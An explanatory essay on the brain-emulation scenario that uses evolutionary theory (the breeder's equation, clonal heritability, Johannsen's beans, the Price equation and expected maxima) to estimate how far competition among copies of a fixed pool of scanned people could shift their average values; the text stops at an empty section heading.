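# Selection among copies of a few scanned people: how far can values shift when the variation is fixed?

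## What is being selected when copies of a few people compete?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. The software, called an emulation, would behave as that person would. If emulations worked and running one cost less than hiring a human, employers would have a reason to fill vacancies with copies of whichever scanned people did the work best. Most workers could then be copies of a few people. The economist Robin Hanson has written about this scenario since the 1990s.

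Competition in such a world would change how many copies each person has, but would not by itself create new kinds of people. The population's make-up would change, perhaps drastically, while the underlying variation stayed fixed, so the scenario is a problem in evolutionary theory as much as in economics.

### Emulations, templates and clans

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that implements the same internal causal dynamics as the original brain, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. It calls a model that only matches the brain's outputs a simulation, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary. That model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report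 that it had none.

It makes sense to treat a person's values as something an emulation inherits, because the emulation would carry over the dispositions behind the person's choices, including choices in situations nobody foresaw. A model built from the person's diary would carry over only the convictions they happened to write down.

Nobody can build a human emulation today. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the largest brain map so far, of a male fruit fly with just over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. An emulation would also require more than a map. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no method has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron at once in any animal, and that researchers do not know which biological details a faithful emulation would need.

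The scenario assumes that engineers eventually overcome these obstacles while still understanding rather little about how minds are organised. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares emulation to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know its language well. If people can copy a mind but cannot redesign it, they have to work with the minds they have scanned, so variation might stay fixed.

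In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes how loading an existing emulation onto blank hardware creates a second one with exactly the same memories and mental habits. From then on, the two have different experiences and drift apart. A template is one scanned person in the state saved at the scan, the starting point for copies. A clan, in Hanson's term, is the set of all copies descended from one template. The pool is the set of templates available for copying, and K is their number.

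### Why cheap copies push wages down

Hanson's 1994 essay makes the argument with the example of a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and does not much care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would not have the original's job, spouse or possessions, so the lawyer asks whether its life would be worth living. She agrees if a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

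The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers, and the wage keeps falling until it reaches her minimum. Other lawyers may find copying repugnant and refuse to do it, but the wage still falls because her copies fill the market. Hanson concludes that wages should drop to near the lowest level that any one such lawyer will accept, and that a large fraction of all contract lawyers should be copies of that one person. His conclusion holds only if there are too many willing copiers for them to conspire to keep wages high, and if governments do not stop them.

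In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to emulated minds, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans.

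These figures are assumptions and conjectures within a scenario. Hanson assumes cheap emulation and competitive markets with little regulation, and he chooses parameter values because they seem most likely or because they keep the analysis simple. In *The Age of Em* he calls the result a "baseline" from which others can work out variations, and describes its contents as "educated and often weak guesses". A tweak that changed someone's values would add a kind of person who was never scanned, so the strict version of the problem excludes tweaks and lets only the templates compete.

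Because copying is cheap in Hanson's market, an able person earns about the same as everyone else but has more copies. This matters more for evolution than the wage level does. In a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted at Econlib, Hanson explains that the usual pay premium for talent should disappear because, when anyone can copy the most skilled worker, that worker is no scarcer than any other. Employers would hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

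The wage argument also applies to computers that do human work without brain scanning. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can perform all economically valuable work, and wages there also converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a human does. But the argument requires computing to be cheap. The 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, on the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips (Nvidia data-centre processors). At that price, hiring a human would be cheaper, and no one would lend to the contract lawyer's copies. The memo also forecasts that human-level AI will arrive well before emulation, whereas Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations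 appear. Hanson's ordering now looks unlikely. The evolutionary question remains, but as a conditional one: if most workers were copies of a few people, what would competition do to them?

Caplan (Econlib, 2016) raised a different doubt, about who those few people would be. He asked why employers with all of humanity to choose from would not copy the most "robot-like" candidates, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, much of what Hanson infers from the behaviour of ordinary humans would be roughly the opposite of the truth. Hanson already describes emulations as workaholics at the level of Olympic medallists and heads of state, though he thinks almost all of them would stay near the range of human variation. Selection can therefore act both when somebody decides whom to scan and when the copies compete. If the people scanned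 were unusually docile, the average copy would be too, even before any competition between copies.

### Why this counts as natural selection

Natural selection can apply even where investors order copies from a factory. The standard argument comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour; those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While these conditions hold, the population evolves.

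Lewontin's conditions for evolution do not include genes. He pointed out that offspring could resemble their parents because of Mendelian inheritance, cytoplasm or culture, and concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve."

Clans of emulations meet all three conditions. Templates vary in skill, temperament, values and the lowest wage they will accept. Some win more work than others, and the money from that work pays for more copies. A new copy starts with the traits that made its predecessor worth copying, so a clan that grows quickly in one round of hiring will tend to grow quickly in the next. If anything, the third condition holds more firmly than it does in animals, whose offspring are never exact duplicates. Hanson says that emulations would pass their values to copies much more reliably than human parents pass theirs to children.

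Selection also does not require anyone to die or even to lack resources. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. Both multiply, but if one divides faster, its share of the population rises. Likewise, an unsuccessful clan could keep all its members and still shrink to a small fraction of the population.

How quickly that happens depends on the size of the advantage. Lewontin cites the evening primrose, in which pollen carrying one version of a gene fertilises 2.7 times as often as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposes it, an advantage of that size cuts the frequency of the weaker version tenfold in 2.3 generations. It also eventually eliminates the weaker version, unless the advantage changes with how common each type is. That exception might well apply to clans. The 1994 essay suggests that a large family of near-identical minds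 could do worse in trades that prize creativity, and a clan with that handicap would stop growing before it had taken every job. This may be one reason to expect many clans to survive rather than a single winner.

Competition among copies selects whole people. Sexual reproduction recombines traits, so a breeder can hope to join one animal's strength to another's temperament. Copying keeps a person's traits together, so an employer who wants a template's diligence also gets that template's politics, sense of humour and attitude to death. Values that make no difference to the work can therefore spread because productive people happen to hold them.

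### Three people and no newcomers

Tracking a value through this process requires a way to measure it. Hanson uses "values" to cover all preferences, desires and moral convictions, and any of these could be measured. His book *The Age of Em* summarises survey research which finds that people and nations differ along two main axes. One candidate is the axis that runs from conformity, security and tradition to self-direction, tolerance and leisure. A value score, written z, measures how strongly a person holds a given value, in standard deviations of the human population, with zero as the human average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores above +1.

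The average score of a population of copies is each template's score multiplied by its clan's share of the population, added up over the pool:

average z = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p_K z_K

where p₁ is the share of the first clan, and so on. The variance measures how spread out the scores are: it is the average squared distance from the mean. Across humanity it equals 1 by definition, and in a population made up of a single clan it is zero, leaving aside whatever happens to copies after copying.

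In an invented example, three templates, Ana, Ben and Cara, each start with 1,000 copies, a third of the total. After some rounds of hiring, Ana has 90,000 copies, Ben has 9,000 and Cara still has 1,000, so their shares are 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The effect on the average value score depends on who holds the value, and the table shows three possibilities. The correlation column shows how closely a clan's score is related to its growth, from −1 (the higher the score, the slower the growth) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the higher the score, the faster the growth).

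| Scores of Ana, Ben, Cara | Correlation with growth | Average before | Average after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 0, +1, −1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| −1, 0, +1 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Competition is equally strong in every row, since the shares change by the same amounts. In the top row the average moves by almost 0.9 standard deviations, a large shift for a human population. In the middle row it hardly moves, because Ana, who wins, holds the value only to an average degree. The corresponding quantity in the wider problem is the value-productivity correlation, ρ, which measures how closely a value score is related to productivity across people. If ρ is close to zero, strong selection on productivity can leave the average value score almost unchanged.

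The variance falls in all three cases, even where the average does not change. Most of the population is now Ana, so selection has less variation to act on. In the top row, further competition could raise the average by only another 0.11, to Ana's own score of +1, because making more copies of these three people cannot produce anyone who scores higher.

Sorting changes how common the existing templates are without adding new kinds. New variation means heritable differences that were absent from the pool at the start, and it can change a population in ways that sorting cannot. Lewontin describes an experiment that shows this. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues placed RNA molecules in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme, where a single molecule was enough to start the whole population. Sorting alone could not have changed a population with only one type. But the enzyme made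 occasional mistakes, and some of the altered molecules copied faster under particular conditions. In the presence of a drug that slows copying, one mutant produced by such a mistake doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes, and the mutant took over.

Hanson's 1994 essay describes both processes. Falling wages first favour the few initial emulations with the most extreme values, those willing to work for the least, until their values dominate. After that, Hanson writes, values can evolve only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. The first stage changes only the proportions of the people who were there at the start, whereas the second needs copies to change after copying and pass those changes on. A forecast that relies on the second stage therefore requires further assumptions.

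If sorting is all that happens, average values can move no further than the score of the pool's most extreme member. The three-person pool illustrates this limit, but we can't infer much from it about how close competition would bring a realistic pool to the limit, or how soon. Animal breeders have long used the breeder's equation to predict how much a trait will shift when they choose which animals reproduce. With some changes, the equation also applies to individuals copied whole.

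## What does the breeder's equation say when individuals are copied whole?

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a very short formula:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the individuals chosen as parents minus the average of the whole group before selection. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that reaches their offspring. According to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, elements of the breeder's equation appear in Karl Pearson's writings of 1903, and J. L. Lush popularised it in 1937. The equation also works for individuals copied whole, but with a different and usually higher heritability.

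### One round of sheep breeding

S alone doesn't show how strict a breeder has been, because the same rule produces a larger S in a more variable group. Breeders therefore divide S by the trait's standard deviation, σ, to get the selection intensity, i = S/σ. The equation then becomes

R = h² × i × σ

If the trait follows a bell curve, i depends only on the fraction of animals kept. The textbook chapter gives 1.27 for keeping the top quarter and 2.06 for keeping the top twentieth.

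In an invented flock, sheep grow 4 kg of wool a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg and a heritability of 0.3. The farmer breeds only from the best 5 per cent of the rams and the best 5 per cent of the ewes. S is 2.06 × 0.5 = 1.03 kg, so the chosen parents average 5.03 kg. R is 0.3 × 1.03 = 0.31 kg, so their lambs will average 4.31 kg as adults. If the farmer chose the rams this carefully but took ewes at random, R would halve, because S is the average for the two sexes (Walsh 2016, *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*).

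### Why the lambs fall back

More than two-thirds of the parents' advantage disappeared in one generation. Francis Galton found the same pattern in human height in the nineteenth century and called it regression. Johannsen (1903) reports in *About Darwinism* Galton's finding that parents who differed from the average by 3 inches had children who differed by 2 inches on average. Galton's sweet peas regressed further. Shull (1905) notes in *Galtonian Regression in the "Pure Line"* that their offspring kept only a third of the parental difference in seed diameter.

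Part of the explanation is luck. A ewe's fleece depends on her pasture and health as well as her genes. A farmer who picks the ewes with the heaviest fleeces therefore picks some genetically ordinary ewes that had a good year, and their lambs do not inherit the benefits of that year.

Sexual reproduction causes a further loss because it breaks up combinations of genes. A sheep carries two versions of each gene and passes only one to each lamb. Some genetic effects depend on which two versions meet in the same animal (dominance), or on which versions of different genes occur together (epistasis). A ram whose fleece depends on a rare combination cannot pass that combination on. It can reliably pass on only the sum of the average effects of its separate genes, which breeders call its breeding value. The variance of breeding values in the flock is the additive genetic variance, V_A. In sexual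 breeding, h² is V_A divided by the total variance of the trait, so genetic differences that depend on combinations do not count toward it.

### What a copy inherits

A rose grown from a cutting keeps its parent's whole combination of genes. For plants propagated this way, Burdon and Shelbourne (*The Use of Vegetative Propagules for Obtaining Genetic Information*) replace h² with the broad-sense heritability, H², which counts all the genetic variance. H² is never lower than h² and is almost always somewhat higher.

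Cuttings also carry over effects that aren't genetic. Burdon and Shelbourne, forest researchers in New Zealand, note that a cutting can retain the age and condition of the tree it came from. In the monkey-puzzle family, a cutting from a side branch may keep growing sideways, apparently permanently. Foresters call such effects topophysis. They mislead a breeder who plans to sow seed, because seedlings don't carry them over. But Burdon and Shelbourne count them as part of the gain from selection if the breeder plans to plant more cuttings.

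A brain scan would carry over far more of the original's condition than a cutting does, from schooling and memories to, perhaps, the mood of the week in which the scan took place. What matters for selection among templates is therefore the clonal variance, V_C, which covers every lasting difference between them, whatever its origin. Clonal heritability, also written H², is the share of the measured differences that V_C makes up. The breeder's equation becomes

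R = H²S

Heritability estimates from twin studies are the wrong numbers to use in this equation when people are copied whole. Twin studies compare identical with fraternal twins to separate the influence of genes on political and moral attitudes from that of upbringing. Suppose such a study gave a heritability of 0.4 for some value, and the templates that employers choose score +1 on it. Their copies will average +1, not the +0.4 that the twin-study estimate would give, because a scan preserves a conviction learned from a grandmother as faithfully as one influenced by genes. The estimate would matter if the templates had children, and even then only the additive part of it would count.

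Error in measuring productivity can lower H² for emulations. Employers have to judge a template's ability by how a copy performed on some task, which depends partly on luck. If they choose the templates with the best results, the next batch of copies will do somewhat worse than those results, for the same reason that the lambs fall short of the farmer's expectations. The copies are as able as the originals, but the employers overestimated the originals.

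### Testing many copies of the same person

Foresters face the same problem with trees and deal with it by planting several copies of each. The forester Kung (1977), in *How Much Genetic Variance Will Be Reduced Through Clonal Selection?*, gives the heritability of the resulting averages as

H² = V_C / (V_C + V_E/n)

where V_E is the variance that luck and local conditions cause among copies of the same clone, and n is the number of copies tested. Averaging over n copies divides the luck by n but leaves the lasting differences alone, so H² approaches 1 as n grows.

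Kung's example is a trial of black walnuts at Purdue University, with 17 clones and about four grafted trees of each. For trunk diameter, V_C was 0.062 and V_E was 0.184. To illustrate, the table extends those figures to larger trials. If the forester kept the best tenth of the clones, their true average would exceed that of the whole group by the amount in the last column, measured in standard deviations of the lasting differences between clones. This column assumes many clones, bell curves and independent luck.

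| Copies tested per clone (n) | H² | True gain from keeping the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 1.75 |

The gain depends on the square root of H², so it grows more slowly than H² does. Walsh writes the breeder's equation as intensity times accuracy times the standard deviation of what parents can transmit. For clones, accuracy is the correlation between the test result and the clone's true worth, which is √H². Testing a single tree per clone gives half the possible gain, and most of the rest comes from the first dozen or so extra copies.

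A thousand copies of a candidate lawyer would take up only computing time, whereas a thousand walnut grafts take up a lot of land. If emulation were cheap, employers could therefore push H² close to 1 for any job whose results they can measure.

Averaging over copies removes only errors that are independent of one another. A thousand identical copies given exactly the same inputs may well make the same mistakes, which would make the test worth little more than a single trial. Results can also depend on the workplace. Burdon and Shelbourne point out that a trial on one site cannot separate a clone's general worth from its suitability to that site. Beavis and Lamkey (2016), in *Selection Response*, explain that plant breeders raise the heritability of their averages by adding environments as well as replicates. By the same logic, a law firm could learn very precisely which template does best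 at that firm and still be wrong about which does best in the rest of the profession.

### Johannsen's beans

The classic demonstration that selection can choose among clones but cannot improve them is the Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen's work on the princess bean, published in *Ueber Erblichkeit in Populationen und in reinen Linien* (1903). The princess bean fertilises itself. After many generations of this, a plant's two copies of nearly every gene are the same, so its descendants are genetically almost identical to it and to each other. Johannsen called such a family a pure line. Shull argued that the same reasoning should hold for plants that reproduce by budding or cuttings.

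*William Johannsen and the Genotype Concept* (Churchill, 1974) describes how Johannsen collected 5,000 beans from a uniform commercial stock in the autumn of 1900. The next spring he planted the 25 lightest, the 25 heaviest and 100 of average weight, along with others for further experiments. At this stage, selection appeared to work in the ordinary way. Heavy beans produced heavier offspring than light beans did, but the offspring were closer to the average than their parents, as Galton would have predicted.

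In 1902 Johannsen planted all the beans from 19 of the 1901 plants, which gave him 19 pure lines. He had recorded the weights of the mother and grandmother beans, so he could use his records to test the effect of selection by comparing, within each line, the offspring of the heavier beans with the offspring of the lighter ones. Their averages did not differ significantly. Johannsen wrote that "the type of the line determines the average character of the offspring."

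LON-CAPA's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations*, an online botany text, reproduces a table by Johannsen that shows the size of the effect across the whole stock. Mother beans in the lightest class, around 20 centigrams, had offspring averaging 43.8 centigrams, while those in the heaviest class, around 70, had offspring averaging 56.0. The mothers differed by about 50 centigrams and their offspring by about 12, roughly a quarter as much.

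That quarter came from differences between lines. A heavy bean is more likely than a light one to belong to a heavy line, so someone who plants heavy beans ends up with more plants from heavy lines. A bean's weight also depends on things like where its pod grows on the plant, which affects how much nourishment it gets. Within a single line, beans differ in weight only for reasons like these, so planting the heaviest ones doesn't make the next generation heavier.

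The result also fits the formula for clonal heritability. A single bean is a poor test of its line because n = 1. The average of a plant's whole harvest is a much better test, and Shull concluded that farmers could safely plant small seeds or small potato tubers if they came from high-yielding plants.

Pearson and his colleague W. F. R. Weldon criticised Johannsen's work at length. But according to Shull, they granted that his main claim might well be true, and the regression they calculated applied to the mixture of lines, where Johannsen had also found regression.

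For emulations, the experiment implies that an employer who runs a thousand copies of Ana and picks the one with the best month has picked a lucky copy. More copies made from Ana's original scan will perform as her copies always have. The comparison with beans fails if the employer copies the successful worker instead of the scan, because the worker, unlike a bean, may have learned something, and the new copies would start with what it learned.

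### The Price equation for a pool of templates

The sheep and walnut examples assume a cut-off that selects some individuals and rejects the rest. In a labour market, however, one clan may grow ninetyfold while another grows ninefold. An equation that George Price published in 1970 applies to any pattern of growth. Price wrote that its mathematics applied "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines, and the derivation applies directly to a pool of K templates.

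Let pᵢ be the share of clan i before a round of hiring and pᵢ′ its share afterwards. The clan's relative copying rate, wᵢ, is its own growth divided by the growth of the whole population, so pᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ. Let zᵢ be the clan's average value score before the round and zᵢ′ its average score afterwards. The change in the population's average score is

Δz̄ = Σ pᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ pᵢzᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all K clans. Subtracting Σ pᵢ′zᵢ and adding it back splits the change into two parts:

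Δz̄ = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)zᵢ + Σ pᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The part on the left comes from changes in the clans' shares. Because pᵢ′ − pᵢ equals pᵢ(wᵢ − 1), and the average of w is 1, this part is the covariance of copying rate with value score. A covariance has the same sign as a correlation, but its size also depends on how widely the two quantities vary. The part on the right, the transmission term, comes from changes inside clans. If every copy keeps its template's values exactly, each zᵢ′ equals zᵢ and the transmission term is zero. What remains is

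Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

*The Price equation program* (2018) gives this reduced form for any case in which the values themselves do not change.

We can check this with Ana, Ben and Cara. They began with equal shares and ended with 90, 9 and 1 per cent, so their relative copying rates were 2.7, 0.27 and 0.03. When their scores are +1, 0 and −1, the average of rate times score is (2.7 + 0 − 0.03)/3 = 0.89. The average score at the start was zero, so this average is also the covariance. It matches the shift we found earlier by directly comparing the average scores at the start and end.

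The covariance between relative fitness and a trait is also the breeder's S, the selection differential for that trait. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* calls this equality the Robertson–Price identity. For exact copies, the response R equals S, so the next batch of copies keeps the full shift in the mean value score that the copying decisions create.

Errors in measuring productivity affect which clans grow, but they do not weaken this inheritance of values. If a value is correlated with true productivity, noisy employer tests will usually make it spread less than perfect tests would, because copying rates will follow true productivity less closely. Luck alone can also shift values. If Ana's clan grew ninetyfold because she happened to win the first big contract, the average score still moves by 0.89, because the equation treats growth from luck and growth from merit the same way. Such accidents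 matter more when the pool is smaller.

Some biologists think the Price equation is empty. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is true by definition and says he was probably the first to call it a tautology. He defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population, and says that predicting several rounds requires added assumptions about how the system behaves.

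The critics have a point about forecasts. We can't use the equation to predict which templates employers will prefer. We also can't find the total change over several rounds by multiplying one round's covariance by the number of rounds, because the clans' shares of the population change. Suppose the three clans go through a second round and grow as they did before, one ninetyfold, one ninefold and one not at all. The average score rises by only 0.10, because Ana's copies already make up 90 per cent of the population.

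### How much variation one round removes

Kung's paper gives a formula for this loss of variation in a large group of clones. If V_G is the variance among clones before selection and V_G′ is the variance among those selected, then

V_G′ = V_G × [1 − i × h² × (i − c)]

Kung writes h² for the clonal heritability called H² above. The cut-off, c, is the lowest test result that is selected, measured in standard deviations above the average, and i is the selection intensity, as before. So i − c is the distance from the cut-off to the average of those selected.

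In Kung's main example, the breeder keeps the best 10 per cent, so i = 1.755 and c = 1.282. The table shows the variance left at three heritabilities, along with the gain in the average, calculated as for the walnuts.

| Heritability of the test | Gain, in standard deviations among clones | Variance left among clones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.76 | 17% |

More accurate tests produce larger gains and use up the variation faster. A poor test lets many mediocre clones through by luck, which keeps the selected group diverse, while those selected by a perfect test all lie above the cut-off in true ability and resemble one another closely. Employers who ran a thousand copies of each candidate would be near the bottom row after one round.

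When the test is imperfect, the selected clones can differ more in their true values than in their test results. In another of Kung's examples, the heritability is 0.9, the total variance is 100 and the breeder keeps a fifth of the clones. The variance of the selected clones' test results falls to 21.9, but the variance of their true values is 26.7. Some weaker clones passed only because luck raised their test results, which hides part of the difference between them and the better clones. Kung warns that the selected clones will differ more when the breeder propagates them again.

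The formula describes the trait that the breeder selects on, which for emulations is productivity. A value only loosely related to productivity would lose much less of its variance. For example, if the pool is large, scores follow a bell curve, the test is perfect and the value has a correlation of 0.3 with productivity, then selection that cuts the variance of productivity by 83 per cent cuts the variance of the value by 0.3² × 0.83, or about 7 per cent.

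However, these figures hold only for a large pool. Keeping a tenth of 1,000 templates leaves 100 people, who could still disagree about a great deal. Keeping a tenth of ten templates leaves one person, so the variance among clans is zero for every value, whether or not it is related to productivity.

Kung thought that breeders who raise trees from seed needn't worry much about a shrinking genetic base, because selection changes genetic variance only slowly in a population that breeds sexually. The change is slow partly because sex reshuffles genes. Walsh shows that selection reduces variance partly by creating correlations between genes, and that when selection stops, reshuffling halves this part of the loss each generation if the genes are unlinked. Copying doesn't reshuffle genes, so variation that a round of hiring removes from the workforce stays out unless somebody goes back to the stored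 scans of the people who weren't selected.

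## How far can sorting a fixed pool move average values?

The average can't move past the score of the pool's most extreme member. Competition would usually move it much less than that, because employers choose templates for their productivity, which may be only loosely correlated with a given value. If the correlation is 0.2, the value's average would typically move by about half a standard deviation in a pool of 100 people, and by about one standard deviation in a pool of a million.

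### Why the average cannot pass the most extreme template

The average score is p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p_K z_K, where the shares p are never negative and add up to 1. If we replace every score z with the highest score in the pool, z_max, no term gets smaller, and the sum becomes z_max × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) = z_max. The average therefore can't be higher than z_max. By the same argument, it can't be lower than the lowest score in the pool.

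The proof assumes only that the pool gains no templates and that copies keep their template's score. It therefore holds whether clans grow through skill, luck or a government order, and even if the favoured clans change every year.

When several values are considered together, the possible averages are more limited than the range of each value suggests. Suppose Ana scores +2 on respect for tradition and 0 on love of risk, Ben scores 0 and +2, and Cara scores −1 on both. On a chart with one value on each axis, the three people are the corners of a triangle, and the average of any mixture of their copies lies inside it or on its edge. An even mixture of Ana and Ben averages +1 on both values, though no single copy scores +1 on both. No mixture can average +2 on both, although it can average +2 on either one.

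If a pool contains copies of only three people, its averages always lie within a triangle whose corners are those three people, even when fifty values are measured. In general, K templates span at most K − 1 dimensions, so a small pool rules out most combinations of average values.

### Where steady competition ends

Suppose conditions stay constant, so that each clan multiplies by the same factor, Wᵢ, in every round. After t rounds, the share of clan i is

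pᵢ(t) = pᵢWᵢᵗ / (p₁W₁ᵗ + p₂W₂ᵗ + … + p_K W_Kᵗ)

Smerlak and Youssef (2016), in *Universal Statistics of Selected Values*, build a general theory of selection on the same rule, which weights each type by its copying rate raised to the power t. Each round multiplies the ratio of a slower clan's size to the fastest clan's by a number below 1, so the slower clan's share shrinks towards zero and the average for every value approaches the fastest-copied template's score. If two clans start at equal size and the fastest grows 10 per cent more per round, the other falls to a hundredth of the fastest clan's size after about 48 rounds. With a 1 per cent advantage, that takes about 463 rounds.

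The average value does not always move steadily towards its final level. In an invented example, Ana's clan triples each round, Ben's doubles and Cara's stays the same size, and their value scores are 0, +1 and −1. With equal starting shares, the average is 0. It rises to 0.17 after one round and 0.21 after two, because Ben's clan is outgrowing Cara's. Then Ana's copies begin to crowd out Ben's, and by the tenth round the average is back down to 0.02. Extrapolating from the first two rounds would have wrongly predicted a lasting rise.

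### How large a shift to expect

If employers can tell which template is most productive, they copy that one fastest. The expected shift in average values therefore depends on what the most productive of K people tends to value.

The simplest assumption is that productivity and the value are jointly normal. Both then follow bell curves, and people who are x standard deviations above average in productivity score ρx on the value, on average. If the K templates are a random sample of humanity, the winner's expected value score is

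expected shift = ρ × (expected maximum of K draws from a bell curve)

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected maximum as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 4.86 for a million. The shifts in the table are illustrations calculated from these figures.

| Templates in the pool (K) | Expected productivity of the best | Shift at ρ = 0.2 | Shift at ρ = 0.5 |
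|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 2.43 |

A workforce that averages +0.65 holds the value more strongly than about 74 per cent of humans. People would notice a change of that size, but plenty of humans already hold the value that strongly. These figures are averages over many possible pools, and in any one pool the winner's score could easily be a standard deviation higher or lower.

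The table also shows how far competition falls short of the limit, which is the highest value score in the pool. In a pool of 1,000 random people, that score should be about +3.24, because value scores follow the same bell curve as productivity. The winner's expected score is only ρ times that, so at ρ = 0.2 competition moves the average about a fifth of the way to the limit.

A larger pool adds little because extreme people become rare so quickly. According to DasGupta and colleagues' figures for the bell curve, one person in a thousand scores more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, one in a million more than 4.75 and one in a billion more than 6.00. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore adds 1.66 standard deviations, but going from there to one in a billion adds only 1.25. At ρ = 0.2, enlarging the pool from 1,000 people to a million shifts the average value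 by only another 0.32 standard deviations.

A common rule of thumb estimates the expected maximum of K draws as √(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. DasGupta and colleagues recommend dropping it unless the sample is "fantastically large", because it gives 5.26 for a million draws instead of 4.86. The formula still shows how slowly the maximum grows with the size of the pool, since squaring that size doubles ln K and multiplies the estimate by only √2.

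### Why the breeder's equation overshoots

For exact copies, the breeder's equation correctly predicts the response to a single round of selection, but *Short-term Changes in the Mean* warns that the response over several generations is much harder to predict, because selection changes the variances the prediction is based on.

In one imaginary population, a forecaster could simply multiply one round's response by the number of rounds. Suppose the pool is infinite, productivity x follows a bell curve, and a template's copying rate is e^(sx), where s measures how strongly employers favour productivity. After one round, the height of the curve at x is proportional to

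e^(−x²/2) × e^(sx) = e^(s²/2) × e^(−(x−s)²/2)

The first factor on the right is a constant and drops out when the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. The second is the original bell curve moved to the right by s, so the average rises by s, the variance stays the same, and the next round can raise the average by s again. *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics* (Smerlak and Youssef, 2015) proves the general result for selection without mutation. If the logarithm of the copying rate starts out normally distributed, its average rises at a constant rate forever and its variance does not change.

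This is possible only because an infinite population includes people with every possible score. With s = 0.5, the average reaches +10 after 20 rounds. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10²³ scores that high, so such a person has probably never existed for employers to copy.

The table compares this forecast with results for a pool of ten templates under the same copying rule. The templates start with equal shares. Each has the average productivity for its rank in a random sample of ten, so productivities range from −1.54 to +1.54.

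| Rounds | Average in the infinite population | Average in the pool of ten | Variance in the pool of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.54 | 0.001 |

The infinite population approximates the fixed pool fairly well for the first two rounds. By the fifth round, its average is higher than the score of anyone in the pool, and the pool has already made four-fifths of the progress it will ever make. The average of a value that has a correlation of 0.2 with the trait being selected would, on average, shift a fifth as far by each round.

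Smerlak and Youssef's 2016 paper reaches the same conclusion for large populations. It finds that the average in a population of N members levels off near the height that only one member in N exceeds. If heights follow a bell curve, this plateau rises only as the square root of ln N.

The same paper shows that populations with the same starting average and variance can have averages that rise at different rates before the plateau. Smerlak and Youssef simulated three populations of a million with the same average copying rate and the same variance, but with normal, gamma and log-normal distributions. The average rose at a slowing pace in the normal population, steadily in the gamma population and at a quickening pace in the log-normal one, because the three had different numbers of extreme members.

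Their 2015 paper also covers populations with a top score. If types are distributed continuously up to that score, the variance eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds cuts it to a quarter. The variance falls faster in small pools because there is a gap between the best template and the runner-up. In the pool of ten, it falls to about a twentieth between round 10 and round 20.

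### Selection before and after the scan

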